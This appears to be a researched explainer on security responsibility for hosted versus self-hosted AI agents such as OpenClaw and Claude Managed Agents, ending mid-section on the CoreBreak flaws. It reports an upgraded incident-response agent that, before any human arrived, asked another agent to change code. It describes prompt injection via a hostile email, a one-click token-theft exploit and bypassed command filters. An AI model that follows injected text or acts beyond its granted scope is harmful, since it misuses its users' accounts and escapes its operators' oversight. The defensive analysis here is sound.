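# Hosted and Self-Hosted AI Agents: Who Is Responsible for Security and How Incidents Are Contained

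## What is the difference between a hosted agent and a self-hosted one?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read files, browse the web or send messages on someone's behalf. It works in a loop, taking a step, reading the result and choosing the next step until the task is complete. The agent needs a computer to run on, and someone has to install the software, update it and notice when something goes wrong. With a hosted agent, also called a provider-managed agent, a company does this for its customers. With a self-hosted agent, the user does it, on a personal machine or a rented server.

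In early 2026, companies began marketing hosted agents as a safer alternative to OpenClaw, a hugely popular open-source agent that people install themselves. Whether hosted agents are safer depends a lot on what goes wrong, because moving an agent to a provider moves only some of its parts.

### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a policy post by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, lists four components of an agent: a model, a harness, tools and an environment. On its own, the model can only read and produce text. The harness is the program that passes messages between the model and the tools and runs the tool calls the model generates. Definitions of the harness vary. Anthropic's post uses the word for the instructions and guardrails the model works under, while *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026), a United Nations University report, includes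 all the software and settings through which a model receives context, uses tools, keeps track of its work and affects anything outside itself. The wider definition is more useful for security because a harness is ordinary software that has bugs and that somebody has to maintain.

Tools are the functions the harness can run, such as reading a mailbox, writing a file or executing a command. Many agents also accept skills, which are add-ons, often made by third parties, that supply new instructions or code. To use a mailbox, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets it act in an account. It also needs memory to carry what it learns from one task to the next. In the OpenClaw-style agents examined in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026), memory is a set of text files, with lasting lessons in one place and daily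 notes in another. The last part is the machine, which is most of what Anthropic means by "environment". The agent may be able to reach any files and networks that the machine can reach.

Suppose a user texts the agent running on her laptop and tells it to answer her unread email. Pirch and colleagues trace a similar request, involving a weather forecast and a spreadsheet, step by step. In OpenClaw, an always-running process called the gateway receives the text and checks that the sender is allowed to give the agent instructions. The harness then builds a prompt from the request, the recent conversation, relevant memories, and descriptions of the available tools and skills, and sends it to the model. The model outputs a tool call to fetch the unread emails. The harness runs that tool on the laptop with the credential for the mail account, adds the result to the message history, and sends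 the whole history back to the model. The model might then output a reply to the first email, and after that a reply to the second. When the model signals that it has finished, or the harness reaches its step limit, the gateway sends a short report to the user's phone.

Most self-hosted agents send their prompts to a model company such as Anthropic or OpenAI instead of running the model on the laptop. Each step adds to the prompt, so the text of the emails is sent too. OpenClaw can keep data on the user's computer, which Business Today counted as an advantage when comparing the two kinds of agent, but only if the user also runs a model locally. The software permits this, but it takes capable hardware.

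A user could also give the same request to Perplexity Computer, a provider-managed agent, by typing it into a web page. The loop then runs on servers that Perplexity controls. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to stop it from reaching anything outside. According to SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* (2026), every task since July 2026 has had its own small virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can create in milliseconds and delete afterwards. Passwords and keys stay outside the sandbox until a step needs them. The system can save the contents of the virtual machine as often as once a minute and keep them for up to a week, so a user can leave and resume later. Perplexity sends the prompts to models from several other companies, so the emails go through two firms instead of one, as they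 did for the laptop user.

In both versions, the mailbox stays with Google, Microsoft or whichever company runs it, the agent has permission to read and send mail, and replies go out under the user's name. The hosted version keeps the agent away from the files on her laptop and has a company maintain the software, but that company also handles her credentials and correspondence.

### Two ways for an agent to go wrong

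A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent. A patch is a code change that removes the flaw, and it protects only machines that have it installed. Agents have vulnerabilities like any other program. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites one in OpenClaw, unrelated to the language model, that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click.

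Prompt injection does involve the model. It is text in material an agent reads, such as an email or a web page, that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. In Anthropic's example, an agent searches an inbox where one email contains an order to forward the last ten messages to a stranger, and a susceptible model might comply. This is possible because the user's request and the stranger's email end up in the same list, as the trace above shows. Li and colleagues write that language models cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from untrusted data, and that training a model to rank them produces a learned tendency, not a guarantee. So a software company can close a vulnerability with a patch, but it can only layer partial defences against prompt injection. Anthropic concedes that its own layers combined are no guarantee.

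### Four arrangements behind two labels

People use "hosted" and "self-hosted" to describe at least four arrangements, and what is true of one may not be true of a similar one.

The agent may run on a personal machine, either the user's everyday laptop or a spare computer such as a Mac mini. There it can work directly with local files and applications, and this access accounts for much of the appeal and most of the danger. By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, so an attacker on the internet can't connect to it directly unless the user allows outside connections.

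Other users install the agent on a rented server. The agent is then "in the cloud" but still self-hosted, because the rental company looks after the hardware while the user looks after the agent. The server holds no family photographs or browser passwords unless the user copies them there. But the user has to connect to it remotely, and a careless setting can leave the agent's control page open to anyone. An exposed instance is a running copy of an agent that strangers can reach from the public internet. Li and colleagues point out that such exposure comes from a decision about hosting and has nothing to do with the choice of model.

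A third group of customers buys a provider's hosted copy of an open-source agent. The Information described one such product, Genspark Claw. Genspark, a Californian start-up, gives each user a virtual computer on Microsoft's Azure cloud with OpenClaw installed. If the agent writes bad code or downloads malware, the damage should "theoretically" stay on that virtual computer. Tencent and Z.ai in China have also announced services based on OpenClaw. The provider runs the machine but did not write the agent, so it may have to wait for a fix from the open-source project before it can pass it on to customers.

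Finally, a provider can run an agent service of its own design, as Perplexity does with Computer. In Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents*, the provider handles the harness, the sandbox, credential storage, memory, permission limits, and a trace of every tool call for later inspection. The customer defines the tasks, tools and guardrails and pays eight US cents per hour of running time on top of the usual model charge. That customer is often another software company. Asana, the project-management software company, used the service to develop its AI Teammates, so people who assign work to a Teammate deal with Asana while Anthropic runs the underlying infrastructure. The operator of an agent, meaning whoever configures it and decides what it may access, need not be the person who uses it or the company that runs it.

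Even these four are not clear-cut. Perplexity also sells a product that runs on a Mac mini in the customer's home and connects to the company's servers, according to TechRadar's *'AI is the Computer'*, and Anthropic lets customers supply their own sandbox. Self-hosted agents can also run in sandboxes. NemoClaw, from the chip maker Nvidia, runs a complete OpenClaw-style agent inside one on the user's own machine. *Perplexity to give away its AI security software* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Perplexity released its sandbox software as open source in October 2026. Self-hosters who set up a sandbox can therefore get some of the isolation that providers advertise.

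### OpenClaw and Perplexity Computer

In November 2025, Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the software that became OpenClaw. He first called it Warelay, and by January it was called Clawdbot. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, he renamed it Moltbot, then OpenClaw three days later. Users message it through apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram or Signal, and it can work across their files, email, calendars and other accounts. Each user chooses the model and how much of the computer the agent can access.

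OpenClaw spread very fast. By 2 March 2026 it had 247,000 stars on GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, where users star projects they like. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 360,000 in May, which made it the sixth most-starred project on the site. Stars measure interest rather than installations, so the number of people who run the agent could be far lower. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over the project. Business Today wrongly reported this as an acquisition of OpenClaw by OpenAI. The difference matters for responsibility because OpenClaw has maintainers, but no company operates the copies that people install themselves.

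Perplexity, until then known mainly for its AI search engine, launched Computer on 25 February 2026. *Perplexity launches ‘Computer’ super agent* (Jones, 2026) described a system that splits a goal, such as producing a website or a report, into tasks and gives each to a specialised sub-agent. It could run for hours or, by the company's account, months. heise online's *Perplexity AI* reported that it used 19 models at launch and was available only on the $200-a-month plan. It offered more than 400 connections to other applications but had no access to the user's own computer.

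Perplexity deliberately left out the user's computer. In an interview for *After months of quiet, Perplexity’s CEO steps into the OpenClaw moment* (Goldman, 2026), its chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, compared agents that run locally with broad access to files, passwords and settings to malware, because they can easily damage data or expose sensitive information. (Goldman paraphrases this comparison rather than quoting it.) Srinivas said Perplexity's Computer was safer and more dependable because it works remotely inside a locked-down environment. He also called it easier, and said that OpenClaw had taken Perplexity's own engineers a long time to set up. Pirch and colleagues, however, attribute OpenClaw's popularity partly to how little setup it needs.

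### The case for hosting

Srinivas argues that if the agent makes a mistake or runs something malicious, the fault stays inside a cloud sandbox and doesn't affect the user's own machine. *Perplexity Challenges OpenClaw With Managed AI Agent*, an analysis on the business news site PYMNTS, adds that a company that runs the whole environment can impose safeguards, monitor what happens and issue updates centrally, whereas OpenClaw leaves configuration and security to the user. Srinivas was selling a competing product, but some support comes from researchers who were not. Pirch and colleagues chose to study OpenClaw-style agents because, to their knowledge, these have "the broadest and least centrally governed attack surface" of any publicly available agents.

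Perplexity's technical staff were more guarded than its chief executive. Less than two weeks after the launch, the company answered a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the paper by Li and colleagues is a lightly adapted version of that answer. They wrote that a cloud-hosted agent adds a new trust boundary (a point where data or commands pass between parties that must rely on each other) and new exposure to the network. Running an agent on your own premises reduces some of that exposure but raises the risk from insiders and bad configuration. They did not call the cloud safer overall in that comparison.

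The case for hosting is really several claims, and any of them could be true while the others fail.

One argument for hosted agents is that their security holes get fixed sooner. A provider can install a patch for all its customers at once, whereas each owner of a self-hosted copy has to learn about the patch and install it. Critics reply that a flaw in the provider's system also affects all its customers at once, and they have to wait for the provider to fix it.

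Supporters of hosted agents also expect them to have a smaller blast radius, which is everything an attacker can read, change or use after taking control of an agent. Malicious code in a cloud sandbox cannot open the documents on a user's laptop. But the most valuable things an agent can access are often the email, calendar and work accounts its user has connected, and an attacker who hijacks the agent can reach those wherever it runs.

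Hosting should also improve incident response, the work of detecting an attack, stopping it and cleaning up, because a provider that sees many agents may recognise an attack on one customer in time to protect the rest. But tenants, the customers whose agents run on the provider's shared infrastructure, also share a risk, since a single break-in at the provider can expose many of them at once.

PYMNTS suggested that a managed environment "may" make responsibility clearer than it is with tools that run independently on employees' devices. Sceptics can point out that Anthropic's advice leaves customers to think carefully about the tools, data and permissions they give an agent, so the provider and the customer may still blame each other for a harmful action.

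Some critics would object to hosting even if it delivered all of this, because it gives a few companies the private data of many people and the power to change or switch off those people's agents.

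## Who has to do what to keep the agent secure?

PYMNTS's suggestion that hosting may make responsibility clearer draws on an older practice called shared responsibility, in which cloud providers publish lists of which security work is theirs and which is the customer's. In the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, AWS handles security "of" the cloud, which covers the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one physical machine among many customers, while customers handle security "in" the cloud, which covers whatever they put on top.

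The division of security duties between AWS and the customer depends on what the customer rents. Someone who rents a bare server has to update its operating system, maintain every program on it and configure the firewall. Someone who rents storage space also leaves the operating system to AWS, but still decides who may open the files. Some duties fall on both sides. For example, AWS patches its own infrastructure, and the renter of a server patches everything they installed. OpenClaw on a rented server still counts as self-hosted because the renter has to maintain both it and the operating system.

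### Who controls each layer of an agent?

Anthropic does not assign owners to its four components of an agent (model, harness, tools and environment) in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. It warns that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a badly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment, and adds that security depends on "choices made by every party involved". Pik (2026), in *Anthropic's Shared Responsibility Security Model for AI Agents, Explained*, interprets the components as a division of responsibility in which the model company owns the model and the organisation that deploys the agent owns the other three. This division fits hosted agents badly, because there the provider runs the harness and the machine. Pik is also the technology chief of Backslash, which sells software for securing the three components he assigns to the deploying organisation.

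It is more useful to ask who is able to change each layer.

Only the company that trained the model can change it, wherever the agent runs. The operator can at most choose a different one. A new model can also change what an agent is able to do with its existing permissions. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, describes an agent that helps the company's staff handle security incidents. His team replaced Claude Opus 4 with Opus 4.5 in that agent and altered nothing else. During an incident, the upgraded agent found the cause before any human had arrived and messaged a second agent on Slack to ask for a code change. A person reviewed the change before it went live, so no harm came of it. Clinton concludes that access limits should not depend on what today's model seems able to do. Where a provider chooses the models, its customers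 may get an upgrade like this without asking for one.

The harness has two parts with different owners, the program and the set of instructions and approval rules. OpenClaw's maintainers write the program and each self-hoster installs it, while the provider of a hosted agent both writes and runs it. The operator supplies the instructions and approval rules under every arrangement.

Tools add more parties. A mail tool involves the company that runs the mailbox, whoever wrote the connector, and the operator who linked the two. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, and the maintainer of an MCP server can change it after an operator has approved it. Pik describes a team that found fourteen MCP servers connected to its agents. Three had been updated in the previous week without review, and one had gained an ability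 since it was approved. This is a vendor's anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible.

Responsibility for the environment is split much as it is for the harness. A provider can run the machine, but the operator still decides which files, sites and accounts the agent can reach from it.

### What OpenClaw leaves to its operator

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes what the software does and doesn't protect against. Its main rule is one trust boundary per gateway. A gateway should serve one person, or a team whose members trust each other, because everyone who can message an agent can use its tools. If the user with the unread email lets a flatmate text her agent, the flatmate can have it read her mail, and OpenClaw's maintainers would not count that as a break-in.

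Anyone who logs in to the gateway as an operator is trusted across all of it. The owner can give teammates named roles that limit what their connections can do, but the maintainers describe these as guardrails for collaboration, not isolation. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read and search the conversations of every other agent on the gateway, including other people's. Users who don't trust each other need separate gateways, ideally on separate machines or at least under separate system accounts. A company that hosts OpenClaw for the public is supposed to run an isolated gateway for each customer.

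The maintainers also list the kinds of security report they close without action, including attacks that consist only of prompt injection. For example, if a stranger's email causes the agent to forward ten messages, and the agent had permission to forward messages, the maintainers would say that no part of OpenClaw had failed. They would treat the case as a vulnerability only if the attack also got past a login, a tool policy or a sandbox.

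This is mostly an honest description, though it may look like a way of disowning the best-known attack on agents. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so no one could keep a promise to repair every case.

Anthropic takes the same position on its hosted service. Its *Cloud environment setup* warns customers that "Model behavior is not a security control". OpenClaw's maintainers advise operators to decide first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and to assume throughout that someone will manipulate the model.

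OpenClaw's default is harder to defend than this advice, because the agent runs commands on the host machine without asking the operator first. The maintainers call this an intentional choice for the trusted single operator, and it was the default in September 2026, the month after version 2.0 came out. It is convenient, because an agent that stops for approval at every command is little use to someone who is out for the day. But it means the project makes the operator responsible for prompt injection while leaving one of the operator's safeguards off by default. Turning approvals on gives only limited protection. The maintainers describe approvals as a check that commands match what the operator intends, and they recommend sandboxes and separate hosts to anyone who needs a strong barrier.

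### What the customer decides in Claude Managed Agents

Each session of Claude Managed Agents gets a fresh sandbox in Anthropic's cloud. In its *Security model*, Anthropic accepts responsibility for the parts it runs, including session integrity and the isolation of customers from one another. In November 2026 it also introduced a version in which customers host the whole service. Pluto Security, a security firm, tested the sandbox in April 2026 and could not get around its network controls (*Inside Claude Managed Agents*, 2026). The firm praised the architecture but called the default configuration "maximally permissive". Customers had to switch on much of the protection themselves, and they still make several of those choices.

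**Network access.** In limited mode, code in the sandbox can reach only the hosts that the customer lists, or none if the list is empty. In unrestricted mode, it can reach anything outside a general blocklist. Unrestricted mode was the default in April 2026, according to both Pluto Security and hi120ki, in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* Anthropic's setup page does not specify the current default. Anthropic now recommends limited mode unless the agent must visit sites that can't be listed in advance.

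**Tools.** The standard set has eight tools, including ones for running commands, writing files and fetching web pages. According to Anthropic's *Tools*, all eight are on when a customer includes the set, but the customer can turn off any of them or start with all of them off.

**Approval.** Under the defaults in Anthropic's *Permission policies*, built-in tools run without approval, while tools from MCP servers require it, so a tool newly added to a server can't run unnoticed. Customers can instead choose the "auto" setting, under which Anthropic's server checks each call, runs those that seem safe, refuses those that seem high-risk, and refers unclear cases to the customer. No tool set in Managed Agents uses this setting by default. However, a mode of the same name became the default in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, according to Anthropic's *Week 32 · August 3–7, 2026*.

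The automatic check also creates a duty that a customer could easily miss. It treats the customer's messages as evidence of what the customer wants, so if a software company passes its users' text along in those messages, the check may allow a tool call it would otherwise refuse. Anthropic tells such companies to require approval for any tool they wouldn't let those users run without review.

**Connected accounts.** According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a customer stores the credential for an outside service in a vault. If a program in the sandbox needs the credential, the sandbox gets only a placeholder, and Anthropic substitutes the real secret as a request leaves for a permitted host. A hijacked agent therefore can't read the stored secret, although it can still misuse the account through its tools. However, if the agent's code uses the secret to obtain a temporary token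 from the service, that token enters the sandbox, where a hijacked agent could read it. The customer has to choose which accounts to connect, restrict each credential to the right hosts, and replace or delete it when necessary.

**API keys.** An API key is the credential that a customer's software uses to call Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that anyone with a key to a workspace could start a session using the credentials stored there, so one leaked key may give access to many accounts. Since November customers have been able to limit which internet addresses Anthropic accepts requests from, but they have to supply the list of addresses themselves.

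Both products run commands without approval by default, so their defaults are more alike than the marketing of hosted agents suggests. The hosted agent runs commands in a disposable sandbox, while the self-hosted agent runs them on the user's own machine unless the operator sets it up differently.

### The duties under four arrangements

The table applies these divisions to the four arrangements from the previous section. The column for hosted copies of OpenClaw is the least certain, because each provider sets its own terms.

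| Duty | Own computer | Rented server | Hosted copy of OpenClaw | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | User installs all updates | User updates the system and agent; rental company patches its infrastructure | Provider installs fixes, often written by OpenClaw's maintainers | Anthropic |
| Isolation | User sets up any sandbox | User isolates the agent; rental company separates its customers | Provider separates customers | Anthropic |
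| Network limits | User | User, including the firewall | Provider, plus any settings it offers the customer | Customer chooses; Anthropic enforces |
| Credentials | User stores, limits and replaces them | User stores, limits and replaces them | Provider's machine holds them; customer limits and replaces them | Anthropic stores them; customer limits and replaces them |
| Choice of skills | User | User | Customer, within the provider's rules | Customer |
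| Permissions | User | User | Customer | Customer |
| Logs | User keeps and reads them | User keeps and reads them | Depends on what the provider records and shows | Anthropic records sessions; customer reads, exports or deletes them |
| Incident notice | User has to notice alone | Rental company can report only on its own systems | Provider knows first about its own systems; terms vary | Anthropic knows first about its systems; customer has to tell its own users |

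### Does hosting make responsibility clearer?

A customer of Claude Managed Agents can't patch Anthropic's harness or check the isolation between tenants, so nobody can reasonably blame the customer when those fail. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* also record that on 7 October 2026 the company restricted the web-fetching tool to addresses that had already appeared in the session, to make data theft harder. Customers did not have to make this change themselves.

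The customer always has to choose an agent's accounts and permissions, even when a provider hosts it, because setting them requires knowing the agent's job. A provider can offer the controls, but Anthropic, for example, doesn't know whether a customer's email agent should send messages or only draft them. Clinton recommends allowing only drafts if the agent also reads web search results, and having a person review each message before it goes out. To keep an agent from deleting a database, he advises removing the delete action from its tools.

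Network limits are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Before the October update, the list of permitted hosts in Managed Agents did not govern the web search and web fetch tools, which run on Anthropic's servers and not in the sandbox. An agent could therefore read pages from hosts the customer had left off the list, even if the customer had done everything expected of them. In April, Pluto Security had found that the service also allowed connections to several addresses for Anthropic's own operations. These addresses did not appear in the customer's settings, which makes it hard to hold customers responsible for the limit.

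The customer is also supposed to monitor what the agent does, but can see only what the provider records and shares. Clinton acknowledged in July that Anthropic's formal audit logs left out activity in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, although organisations could stream a record of each tool call to their own monitoring systems.

An agent may also do damage without an attacker, by following bad instructions while staying within its permissions. Pik, drawing on an analysis by Ilya Kabanov, points out that all seven example incidents in the US government's main guide to incident response begin with an attacker. An organisation that built its alarms around such a guide might not notice this kind of damage, and the provider would see only a customer's agent doing what the customer had allowed.

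Clinton is unclear about who is accountable in cases between two extremes. At one extreme is an agent that does one job for a business through its own narrowly limited account. At the other is an employee using an agent on a laptop. Clinton holds the employee accountable for the result there, which suits Clinton's employer because it sells the agent. Between these extremes are agents that carry a person's authority into systems the person isn't watching, and Clinton concedes that accountability there "gets ambiguous". Long-running hosted agents, which work for hours after the user has closed the browser, often belong in this middle group.

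When more companies are involved, it can be harder to know whom to contact about an incident. Someone who gives work to one of Asana's AI Teammates may not know whether to call Asana or Anthropic if something looks wrong. AWS's model, OpenClaw's trust model and Anthropic's security model all divide up the work of preventing incidents, but none sets out who must tell whom after one, so that depends on contracts and the law.

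Self-hosting makes it clear who is responsible for what, because the user does nearly everything except write the patches and train the model. Hosting gives the customer fewer duties, but more of them depend on what another company does.

### Duties that nobody performs

Even a clear division of responsibility may not do much to protect data. In June 2017 Deep Root Analytics, an American data firm, exposed 198 million voter records in a misconfigured AWS storage space, although it was clear which security tasks belonged to AWS and which to the customer. Pik recounts that AWS's infrastructure had worked and that encryption and access controls were available, but Deep Root hadn't turned them on.

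Critics of shared responsibility can also argue that assigning a duty to someone who can't perform it protects nobody. OpenClaw's maintainers expect users to understand trust boundaries, install updates, vet skills and build a sandbox, even users who liked it because it needed little setup. Approval prompts have a similar weakness. Pik cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests as evidence that they approve without reading, though most of those requests may have deserved approval. But Anthropic also reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated prompts. Pik, a security company's technology chief who runs nine agents for his own work, says that by the third day he was approving file changes without reading them. If he does this, ordinary users probably will too.

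Defenders of shared responsibility rightly reply that some of these duties can only belong to the user, since only she knows what she wants done in her mailbox. But a provider or an open-source project can choose defaults that are safe for people who never open the settings, because nobody makes any other security decision for those people. OpenClaw's default is poor by this standard, because it runs commands on the host without asking. The defaults of Managed Agents are somewhat safer, because the sandbox contains some of the damage and MCP tools need approval before they run.

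Large organisations can do much more. Clinton's list of controls includes company sign-in for agents, lists of approved connectors, central monitoring and a switch that disconnects every user's accounts at once. Some of the finer controls come only with Anthropic's enterprise plans, and all of them need staff who know how to use them. A private user who moves to a hosted agent no longer has to do the patching or most of the isolation work, which she was unlikely to do well. She still has to make decisions about accounts and permissions, without a security team to help her.

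## Does central patching close security holes faster?

A flaw in an agent remains dangerous until someone reports it, the maintainers write a fix and release it in a new version, and whoever runs the software installs that version. With a hosted agent, the provider installs it, and customers may never learn that there was a flaw. Users who host their own agents must install it themselves, and some never do.

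Hosting doesn't automatically speed up the other stages, since a provider can also be slow to write a fix. There is more evidence about slow self-hosters than slow providers, partly because anyone can scan the internet for copies of OpenClaw, but outsiders can't see which version a provider runs.

### A one-click flaw in OpenClaw

The OpenClaw flaw that let an attacker run code after a single click is publicly listed as CVE-2026-25253. If a user clicked a malicious link or visited a malicious site, the attacker could get the token that unlocks the user's gateway. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the attacker could then change the user's sandbox and tool settings and run commands. OpenClaw accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but the attack got around this by going through the user's browser.

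Researchers at DepthFirst found the flaw, according to University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*. OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix in version 2026.1.29 on 30 January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Bug Enables One-Click Remote Code Execution via Malicious Link* (2026). The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The official catalogue entry, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), appeared on 1 February, and press coverage began the next day.

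The maintainers correctly made a fix available before the public announcement. Users who updated on 30 January were safe from the flaw by the time most attackers could have read about it. After the announcement, everyone else was running software with a publicly described hole. The University of Toronto told its staff that there was no confirmed widespread exploitation, but this is only mildly reassuring because nobody monitors most self-hosted copies for break-ins.

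OpenClaw can update itself, but OpenClaw's *Automatic updates* lists this feature as off by default as of September 2026. The gateway logs a note about new versions when it starts, according to a copy of OpenClaw's documentation, but someone who talks to her agent through WhatsApp is unlikely to read that log. OpenClaw explains elsewhere in its documentation that updating the main program does not update third-party plugins or anything the user has fixed at a particular version. Users also have good reason to put off updates, since updates sometimes break things. In a post on the OpenClaw blog, Jason Sy explains why the project found updates hard to get right.

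### What the scans counted

Several security companies scanned the internet for exposed instances of OpenClaw in early 2026, and their totals range from about 21,000 to 135,000.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reported 21,639 OpenClaw control pages on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys searched for pages whose titles contained one of the software's two older names, Clawdbot and Moltbot. The true total was probably higher, because the search missed versions installed under the OpenClaw name.

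SecurityScorecard, a company that sells security ratings, published a larger count on 9 February of 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses, according to SiliconANGLE. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reported that 63% of the deployments were vulnerable and that attackers could take over 12,812 instances remotely. But SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives the vulnerable share as 35.4%. The company updated its figures every 15 minutes, so the two percentages may come from different moments. The higher one may also include milder weaknesses, because the 12,812 instances open to takeover are 32% of the total, which is close to the lower percentage.

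SecurityScorecard's count later reached 135,000, according to *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), by the security blog CyberDesserts. CyberDesserts then searched Censys's data on 31 March and found 63,070.

| Date (2026) | Instances | Who counted | How they recognised OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Page titles with the two older names |
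| 9 February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Site icons, security certificates and address records |
| February peak | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Similar fingerprinting, according to CyberDesserts |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, with Censys data | Software fingerprints on four network ports |

CyberDesserts interprets the last two rows as a 53% fall in about six weeks and attributes it to the security warnings. This may be right, but the two figures come from different companies' scanners. Between the two counts made with Censys's data, in January and March, the number of exposed instances almost tripled. That comparison is no more reliable, because the searches looked for different things. CyberDesserts notes that two scanning methods used on the same day can produce counts that differ by a factor of 1,000.

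The totals don't measure how many copies an attacker could break into. Most of the control pages that Censys found required a token for access, and some exposed instances were running patched versions. SecurityScorecard linked 549 instances to earlier breach activity, but this doesn't establish that anyone got in through OpenClaw. The scans also missed many vulnerable copies. CVE-2026-25253 affected unpatched agents on laptops with the default settings, but none of the totals include them. Owners of rented servers can also drop out of the count by closing the port that scanners look for, which doesn't update the software.

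The scans found a large share of the exposed instances on rented servers. On 31 March, about half were on the clouds of three Chinese companies, with 14,000 at Tencent, about 12,000 at Alibaba and 5,400 at Baidu. CyberDesserts found most of the rest at European and American cloud providers. In January, Censys had put at least 30% on Alibaba's cloud, though it warned that its scanners may cover some networks better than others. These users had moved their agents from their own computers to professionally run data centres, but they still had to patch the agents themselves.

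### How much time does the last step cost?

The February scan gives a rough idea of how fast people updated. In the *SecurityScorecard STRIKE report*, a third-party analysis, 39.5% of the instances still had the name Clawdbot on their control page, 38.5% had Moltbot and only 22% had OpenClaw. The OpenClaw name and the fix for CVE-2026-25253 came out within about a day of each other, so the 78% with older names almost certainly lacked the fix some ten days after its release. Both published percentages for vulnerable instances are lower than 78%, so they may be too low for this flaw.

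In a hypothetical case, 40,000 copies need a patch on the day it comes out, and half of those still unpatched are updated every 30 days. This leaves 20,000 unpatched copies after 30 days, 10,000 after 60 and 5,000 after 90. Adding up the number of unpatched copies on each day gives a total in instance-days. If the decline is smooth, the total is 40,000 × 30 ÷ ln 2 (ln 2 is about 0.693), or about 1.7 million instance-days, which is an average of 43 days per copy. If a provider ran all 40,000 copies and patched them within one day, the total would be at most 40,000 instance-days.

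The 30-day figure is an assumption, but the scan suggests it is close. If 22% of users update in ten days, and the same share of the remaining users updates every ten days after that, half will have updated after about 28 days. Some of the 22% must have been new installations rather than updates, so the real pace was probably slower. But the scan missed careful users who kept their gateways off the internet, and they may update faster.

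Copies that stay unpatched add a lot to the total. If a tenth of the 40,000 copies never update, those 4,000 add almost 1.5 million instance-days in a year.

Automatic updates would remove most of the gap. With the sample settings in OpenClaw's documentation, each copy waits six hours after a stable release and then installs it within the next twelve. If all 40,000 copies did this, the average wait would be 12 hours and the total about 20,000 instance-days, no worse than the provider's total in the example. This assumes every machine is on and every update works, which is optimistic for laptops. Still, most of the provider's advantage in the example comes from installing patches without asking anyone, and OpenClaw could offer self-hosters the same by turning automatic updates on by default.

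Instance-days are also a crude measure of danger. Attackers may exploit a flaw within hours of its announcement, in which case the difference between 30 days and 60 hardly matters, or they may never exploit it.

### Six advisories a day

A self-hoster who installed version 2026.1.29 and never updated again would soon have been vulnerable again. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counts 470 security advisories against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026, or more than six a day. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit that lasted until mid-February. Another 150 arrived in the last twelve days of February, while the maintainers were still merging patches for the earlier ones, and 247 followed in March and April.

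Most of the advisories concerned flaws that a patch can fix. The gateway accounted for 121 advisories, including 7 critical ones, and the connections to messaging apps for 119. Only 11 concerned the text that the model reads, which is where prompt injection happens. That low count doesn't show that prompt injection was rare, because OpenClaw's maintainers close reports that consist only of prompt injection. Still, installing patches quickly would have helped with most of what researchers found.

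Patches worked less well where many flaws had a common cause. OpenClaw's filter judged whether a command could run by its wording. Researchers kept finding commands that it misjudged, and these make up many of the 77 advisories against it. Patching one left the others in place. Suwansathit and colleagues blame the design, in which many parts of the program decide separately whom to trust and no single boundary covers them all. A company that sells hosted copies of OpenClaw could still have this problem even if it installed each patch within the hour.

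The number of reports also slowed down the people who write the fixes. OpenClaw said on its blog that it had received 109 reports marked critical by their senders. The maintainers had published 14 and closed 95 as invalid. Some of the rejected reports objected that the agent can run commands, which is its intended function. According to the post, security advisories used to arrive about five times a year, and the old process for handling them stopped working when they reached fifteen a day.

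Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a programme in which the security firm's engineers and OpenAI's models look for flaws in important open-source software. In its first week, the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 projects. Trail of Bits sent the projects 64 proposed code changes. It also acknowledged that models were giving overstretched maintainers more findings than they could handle, many of them plausible but false.

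OpenClaw was one of the projects that Trail of Bits audited, and the results came out in September. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), an AI-written summary of the project's own account, reports that the auditors confirmed 24 flaws, with 2 rated high in severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. The maintainers released the fixes in version 2026.8.1 and in 2026.7.33, a long-term version for users who want fewer changes. One lesson was that when an owner withdraws someone's access, the change has to apply immediately to tasks that are already running.

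The audit is good news about OpenClaw's code, although OpenAI sponsored the audit and employs OpenClaw's founder. Human reviewers checked what the models found, so the maintainers received a short list of real flaws instead of many doubtful ones. But each flaw an audit uncovers also gives self-hosters another update to install. If AI keeps making flaws easier to find, users who don't update will fall behind faster than they did in the spring.

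### CoreBreak, one kind of flaw in three companies' products

OpenClaw is hard to compare with a hosted agent because they are different programs with different flaws. CoreBreak, a group of flaws in agent-building products from AWS, Google and the web-hosting company Vercel, allows a closer comparison. Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi named the flaws and presented them at the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026.

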